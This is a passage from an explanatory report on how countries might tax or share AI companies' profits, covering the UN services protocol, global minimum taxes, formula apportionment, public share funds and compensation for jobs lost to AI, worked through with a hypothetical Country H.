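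A country without treaties might still benefit from joining. Most large exporters of services do not give their companies relief for foreign taxes on remote services unless a treaty requires it. In the second row, the supplier could owe €24m to H and another €30m at home. Under the protocol, it would pay €30m in total and have less reason to raise its prices in H. H would give up €4m a year in exchange, assuming it could have collected the €24m.

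The clause on the relationship with existing treaties is still a placeholder that refers to a separate article of the convention. The July draft of that article left countries' rights and obligations under existing agreements unchanged, but if one country asked to renegotiate a treaty to bring it into line with the convention, the other would have to negotiate in good faith. Some governments supported this duty in August, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. A duty to negotiate is weaker than an override, because the talks could go on for years without an agreement.

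European governments generally want each country to list the treaties that the protocol would change, as they did in an earlier OECD agreement against profit-shifting. H would then gain only if the countries whose companies it wants to tax consented, as under the subject-to-tax rule.

Switzerland suggested combining optional and compulsory clauses. The African Group rejected making every clause optional, and Ghana said little would remain of the protocol if countries could opt out of its main rules. India opposed any arrangement that made a country's right to tax depend on another country's consent. The official leading the August talks noted that joining the protocol was already optional.

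Tax Justice Network wants the text to state that the protocol overrides earlier treaties, with no opt-outs. Some exporting countries might then not join at all, but allowing opt-outs could let them use the protocol's limits against countries that have no treaty with them while keeping the old treaties that favour their companies.

### Majority votes and optional membership

The negotiating committee aims for consensus but can decide by a simple majority, so no single country can block the text the way the United States could have blocked Amount A. In August, European delegates complained that the official in charge had dropped an alternative draft without explanation. She told them that a handful of OECD countries did not form a majority. Belgium's delegate asked why dissenting countries should contribute if a vote would settle the matter, and a few European delegates stayed away from part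 of an afternoon session.

The African Group was also unhappy, because its draft had not been adopted either. Its members see gross taxation as necessary in practice because they cannot realistically audit foreign companies' profits. Italy, the UK, France, the Netherlands and Japan were among the countries that opposed relying on gross taxation, and Italy wanted net taxation to be the main method.

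A majority can approve the protocol, but each country decides whether to join. The countries that export the most services have the least to gain from joining. Many of them buy more services from the United States than they sell to it, so American membership would have given them a reason to accept new taxes on their own exports. Heitmüller thinks some might still join, because the protocol could give their companies lower gross rates and more certainty in countries that have no tax treaty with their home country. If enough of them stayed out, H could have a right to tax that few home countries of AI companies recognised.

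The disagreement continued in Nairobi on 4 December, when Ireland, speaking for all 27 EU members, called for optional protocols and said that only countries that explicitly agreed should have to change their existing commitments, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025). The Netherlands is also reviewing its policy outside the UN, and held a consultation this autumn on withholding taxes on services in its own tax treaties, according to an October report by Ku, Kleimann and Gu, *Netherlands considers tax treaty policy shift on service withholding taxes* (2026).

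## Proposals to share AI profits between countries

The UN draft would treat an AI subscription like any other online service. Researchers, campaigners and politicians have made more ambitious proposals, mostly for a future in which a few AI companies earn far more than they do now and employ few people. Some of these proposals would change the tax rules, some would give the public shares in the companies, and others would rely on the companies' own promises.

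### A higher tax on the most profitable companies

The Windfall Trust began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The Trust originally aimed to create a worldwide income floor, starting with the poorest people, and now also publishes ideas on tax. Its paper *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes making the largest and most profitable corporate groups pay a higher rate than other companies by raising the numbers in both of the OECD's pillars.

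The argument for sharing AI profits starts from the tax that governments lose when profit replaces wages. Across the OECD, income tax and social contributions take about 35 per cent of the cost of employing someone. If €100,000 of labour costs became €100,000 of profit, a government taxing companies at 24 per cent, about the OECD average, would collect €24,000 instead of €35,000, before any tax on dividends. Country H taxes profit more heavily than wages, so it loses revenue only because the profit appears abroad. The Windfall Trust also worries about profit appearing abroad, and gives the example of Google, which pays more than 80 per cent of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there.

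The plan would spread the tax more widely by raising market countries' share of residual profit from Amount A's 25 per cent to 30, 40 or 50 per cent. H would then collect €6m, €8m or €10m from the example company. Even €10m is little more than half the wage tax H has lost.

The Windfall Trust expects this change to affect which countries collect the tax but not the total collected. In the example, however, the total rises, as it would under Amount A. At a 50 per cent share, Country H would gain €10m, Country L would lose €2m and the company would pay €8m more.

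The plan would also raise the minimum rate, perhaps to 25 per cent. L's top-up on its €3bn of profit would double to €600m. A €360m top-up would apply for the first time to the example company's American profit, which is taxed at 21 per cent. H would still get nothing, because the order of collection would stay the same. No other government could collect the €360m as long as the US exemption lasts.

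If both changes took effect and L collected its full top-up, L would be taxing profit at 25 per cent too. Moving profit from L to H would then cost the company nothing, so the company would have less reason to oppose the higher share. H's €10m would come entirely out of L's budget, which would give L more reason to oppose the higher share.

The Windfall Trust guesses that a 25 per cent minimum would raise at least $400bn a year, on the grounds that most countries' effective rates lie between 15 and 25 per cent. It compares this with an OECD estimate of $155bn to $190bn for the 15 per cent rate. A newer, lower OECD estimate allows for the US exemption, so $400bn looks optimistic unless American groups rejoin the system.

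Higher rates for large companies would also encourage them to split up. The minimum tax counts the revenue of a whole group, so owners could not avoid the higher rates by setting up more subsidiaries and would have to separate the businesses completely. Getting governments to agree is a harder problem. The Windfall Trust concedes that tax experts will be deeply sceptical, and presents the plan as long-term. It argues that crises change what governments will accept, citing the many that began sending money directly to citizens during the pandemic.

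A single legislature could pass something similar for its own companies. Clausing has proposed a higher American tax rate for roughly the largest 2 per cent of corporations, along with a strong minimum tax in each country. She projects that the package would raise about $4tn between 2030 and 2039. All of it would go to the US Treasury, so H would receive a share only if Congress chose to pass some on.

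### Dividing worldwide profit by formula

Amount A would divide only part of a multinational's profit between countries and leave the rest where the company books it. The Tax Justice Network wants governments to tax multinationals on their worldwide profit and divide all of it according to where their workers and sales are. It estimates that this would raise an extra $350bn a year at current tax rates, roughly three times the OECD's estimate of what the minimum tax raised in 2024.

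In August 2026, the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, asked negotiators in the UN talks to let the services protocol's members adopt a formula for the net option, in place of the draft's undefined "reasonable allocation". It pointed out that even the airlines' trade body has accepted dividing profit between countries according to their share of gross revenue, as a fallback where a company's home country cannot have the sole right to tax.

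The allocation key determines how much of the example company's €12bn profit H can tax, because the company makes 1 per cent of its sales in H but has no staff or assets there.

| Allocation key | H's share of the profit | Tax at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Sales only | 1% | €30m |
| Half sales, half payroll | 0.5% | €15m |
| One third each for sales, payroll and assets | 0.33% | €10m |
| Payroll only | 0% | €0 |

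Sharing profits between countries by payroll is attractive to a country with many workers until software replaces them. Suppose an American bank earns €3bn, pays its staff €6bn worldwide and employs the 20,000 workers in H directly. Their €120m of wages is 2 per cent of the bank's payroll, so H could tax €60m of the bank's profit and collect €15m. If the bank replaced these workers with software, H would lose the €15m as well as the €18m in wage tax. It would also get no share of the software supplier's profit, because the supplier's staff are in the United States.

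Counting employees instead of wages would increase both H's gain and its loss. If the bank had 100,000 staff, H's workers would be 20 per cent of them, and H would collect €150m until they lost their jobs. Governments could make the loss more gradual by using average staff numbers over the previous ten years, so that H's share shrank by a tenth each year. This would give H time to adjust its budget, but the revenue would eventually end.

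American states have divided company profits by formula for about a century. Most used to give equal weight to sales, payroll and property, but most now count only sales, partly because counting payroll raises a company's tax when it hires in the state. The European Commission proposed a three-part formula for the EU in 2011, with half of the labour part based on pay and half on headcount, but member governments never agreed to it. Counting only sales avoids the problem with payroll, but the bank's purchase of the software would still count as an American sale.

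### Pledges, public shares and a global fund

Some plans do not depend on tax treaties. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold. They argued that signing would cost a company little on average, because windfall profits are unlikely, and could improve its relations with staff, customers and governments.

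A low expected cost to the company also means a low expected payment to everyone else. Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, gives the example of a threshold of 1 per cent of world output, which is more than $1tn a year. The example company's €12bn of profit is far below that. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* points out that companies can also shift, hide or reinvest profit to stay below a threshold. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note that giving profit to outsiders could conflict with directors' legal duty to shareholders, though they think a binding promise made early would be more likely to hold.

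A company can drop its own rules for sharing profits, as OpenAI did. It originally capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it removed the cap, and the non-profit took a stake of about 26 per cent instead. The company has since suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" to spread the gains from AI, according to *OpenAI Floats “Public Wealth Fund” to Distribute Profits* (Sharma, 2026).

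Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its own fund in October 2026. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares, if stockholders approved, and that its board could add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. It named disruption to workers as one possible use and mentioned payments to "specific populations", but did not say in which countries. Three days later, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

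Governments could also take shares by law. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the American law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that generative AI companies would pay in shares instead of cash. They argue that the tax would reach companies that have no taxable profit yet, which an income tax cannot do. They expect owners to challenge it in court as an unconstitutional seizure of property.

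In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public a 50 per cent stake in the largest AI companies (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would cover companies with more than $200m in annual sales, and the president would choose a commission, confirmed by the Senate, to run the fund (Fortune, 2026). Sanders expects the $7tn fund to pay a 5 per cent dividend of $350bn, or about $1,000 for each American. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* objects that public stakes of this kind help only the small share of the world's people who hold a US passport. It adds that a government that owns AI shares may be reluctant to regulate the companies or to let new competitors threaten their profits.

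Yelizarova would extend the principle to everyone through a global dividend, which would pay each person a regular sum, beginning with the poorest communities. The money could come from shares in AI companies, from taxes, or from a charge on large firms that replace their workers. Her model is Alaska, which pays residents $1,000 to $2,000 in a typical year from its oil revenue. But Alaska controls the oil and can set conditions for companies that want it, while H has little that an AI company needs.

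Dennis and colleagues describe two other kinds of global fund. One would make grants with money from AI companies and the governments of leading AI countries. The other would buy shares along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends, so its income would rise with the industry's value and, presumably, with the disruption AI caused. In *Global Justice Report*, Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) propose a much broader Global Justice Fund that would pay dividends to countries. An article summarised by TaxProf Blog (2026) proposes a trust fund to link revenue from the OECD's reforms to the UN's development goals.

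The table applies these ideas to the example company. It assumes that the company pays out all its profit as dividends and that H has 0.5 per cent of the world's population, or about 41 million people.

| Plan | Source of money | Who receives it | What binds the payer | Country H's annual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Profit above a threshold, such as 1% of world output | Whoever the contract names | A contract the company chooses to sign | €0 |
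| Company's own fund | 5% of its shares | Whoever the company chooses | The company's own rules | €3m if everyone in the world gets the same |
| Sanders bill | 50% of the shares | Americans | American law, if Congress passes the bill | €0 |
| Global fund with the same stake | 50% of the shares | Everyone equally | A treaty that nobody has drafted | €30m |

The last row equals what H would collect if it could tax 1 per cent of the company's whole profit, but that is only about 73 cents per person. A fund that started with the poorest countries might initially give H less.

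Shares could raise money even when the company makes no profit. If investors valued the no-profit version of the company at €200bn, a fund holding 5 per cent could sell its shares for about €10bn. H's share, based on population, would be a single payment of €50m. After the sale, the fund would have no claim on later profits. H could not require the shares itself, because the company that issues them is American.

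None of these plans gives the richer countries a strong reason to pay. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 OECD countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. They think it might work better to share AI's benefits with countries that accept common safety standards for AI in return. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford's AI governance programme, likewise pairs redistribution with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

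Earlier bargains in other fields are discouraging. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) says that poorer countries have usually failed to get a fair return for the genetic material they share with foreign researchers, including material used for pandemic medicines. The paper suggests that a country with a large market, such as India, could bargain for better terms. A country like H, with 1 per cent of one company's sales, would need to negotiate as part of a group.

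### Paying countries for lost jobs

Apart from Yelizarova's charge on firms that replace their workers, none of these plans depends on how many jobs a country has lost. A fund could try to compensate countries directly for those losses. H's payment would be easy to calculate if everyone agreed on the number of jobs lost. H loses €900 of wage tax for each €6,000 job, so 20,000 lost jobs would justify €18m a year.

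The number of jobs lost to AI would be hard to agree on, because it depends on how many jobs H would have had without AI. Suppose that employment in H's call centres fell from 100,000 to 80,000. If the industry would otherwise have grown to 105,000, AI cost H 25,000 jobs and the payment should be €22.5m. If employment would have fallen to 90,000 anyway because customers were moving to self-service apps, AI cost H 10,000 jobs and the payment should be €9m. H would argue for the first figure, and the AI companies for the second. A rule that counted only falling employment would give nothing to the Philippines, where the industry is still growing, even if it would have grown faster without AI.

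Even with excellent data, economists disagree about whether AI or remote work caused a fall in junior hiring. The Windfall Trust reports that Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied hundreds of millions of hires and job advertisements in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia. Junior hiring had fallen most in occupations exposed to AI, but many of those jobs also suit remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and train. When they tested both explanations together, remote work still predicted the fall and the effect of AI disappeared. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger replied with data on companies that had adopted AI, where junior hiring fell just as much in jobs unsuited to remote work. The Windfall Trust thinks both causes probably matter. Few countries where AI displaces workers have records detailed enough for either test.

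Two public schemes have faced the same problem. One, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, began in the 1960s and gave training and income support to workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Officials investigated each case to decide whether imports or a move abroad had contributed enough to the layoffs. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, when its legal authority lapsed. Its investigators could ask American employers for records, but officials in H could not demand them from an American bank.

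The EU's Globalisation Adjustment Fund, set up in 2006, is a closer precedent because it moves money between countries. A member state applies after a large round of layoffs, and the EU budget pays part of the cost of retraining the workers and helping them find new jobs. At first the state had to show that globalisation had caused the layoffs. Since 2021 any major restructuring in which at least 200 workers lose their jobs can qualify, whatever the cause, including automation. The EU could drop the requirement to prove the cause because its members already share a budget, which H does not do with the United States.

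A global fund without such a budget would probably need a simpler measure. The table divides €100m between H and a poorer country with the same population. Income per head is €4,000 in H and €1,000 in the other country. H has 3 million workers in occupations exposed to AI, and the other country has 1 million.

| Measure | Country H | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | €50m | €50m |
| Population divided by income per head | €20m | €80m |
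| Workers in exposed occupations | €75m | €25m |

Population and income are easy to check but have little to do with AI. Dividing the money by income sends most of it to a country with fewer office jobs to lose. Exposure to AI comes closest to the fund's purpose. Researchers estimate it by judging how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, and a fund could use worker counts from an earlier date so that governments could not inflate them. But an exposed worker may keep the job and become more productive. The scores are also crude. The Windfall Trust warns that they distinguish analysts from carpenters better than they distinguish one kind of analyst from another.

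Yelizarova's charge on firms that replace their workers would avoid part of the problem, because the firm knows which jobs it has cut. Suppose the bank had to pay €900 a year for each of the 20,000 jobs and the fund passed the money to H. H would get back its €18m, even though the software was sold in the United States. AI suppliers would enforce the charge by refusing access to firms that did not pay. Yelizarova admits this depends on suppliers and customers cooperating against their own interests. A bank that had hired a local outsourcing firm could also say that it had ended a contract and cut no jobs of its own.

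### Consumption taxes and cheaper AI

Some economists would rather tax consumption than profit. The Windfall Trust lists higher consumption taxes, an idea it credits to Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, among other options for an economy with less paid work. The advantage of consumption taxes is that people do most of their spending in the country where they live, whereas a multinational can move its profit abroad.

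A value-added tax works better for a country where the owners of AI companies live and spend. If H charged 15 per cent and households bought a quarter of the €400m of services the company sells there, H would collect €15m. But H would lose about €13m of the same tax if the displaced workers had spent all of their €102m annual take-home pay on taxed goods. The new revenue would also come mainly from H's own households, while the profit would be spent and taxed elsewhere.

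A destination-based cash-flow tax is a more ambitious version. It taxes what companies sell in a country, minus their costs there, and leaves exports untaxed. Wolters Kluwer's *Why Europe should strategise on the U.S. DBCFT debate, and fast* explains that tying such a tax to the place of investment would keep the distortions of today's corporate tax, which is the argument for tying it to the customer's country. Because the example company has no costs in H, H could tax its full €400m of sales and collect €100m at 25 per cent. But H would have to stop taxing its exports, including its outsourced office work. A country that sold more abroad than it bought would lose revenue overall.

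Other critics doubt that poor countries need transfers. Dennis and colleagues accept that sharing schemes may be redundant if AI spreads through the market. By 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's free Llama 2 models, and prices for the leading systems were falling. Competition could be worth more to H than tax revenue. H's sales account for €80m of the example company's residual profit. If rival suppliers forced prices down until that profit disappeared, H's buyers would save €80m a year, eight times what H would collect at a 50 per cent market share.

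Part of the reply is that AI is expensive for people in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues calculated in 2025 that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, or roughly 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. They also note that people can spend cash on whatever they need most, while access to AI is useful only to those with a device, electricity and the skills to use it. Falling prices weaken the argument about cost more than the argument about usefulness.

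Even very cheap AI might not help the people who lost their jobs. The €80m would go to the firms and households in H that buy the service, so the government would have to tax some of it to support the 20,000 workers.
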